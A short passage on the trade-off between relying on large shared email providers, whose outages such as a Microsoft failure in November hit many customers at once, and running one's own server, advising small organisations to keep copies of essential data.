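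When many organisations rely on a few large providers, one failure can affect them all at once. When Microsoft's service failed in November, customers all over the world lost access to their email, whereas a mistake on a library's own email server affects only that library. For most small organisations, an occasional shared outage is probably still better than a server that nobody patches, provided they keep copies of anything they couldn't work without for a day.
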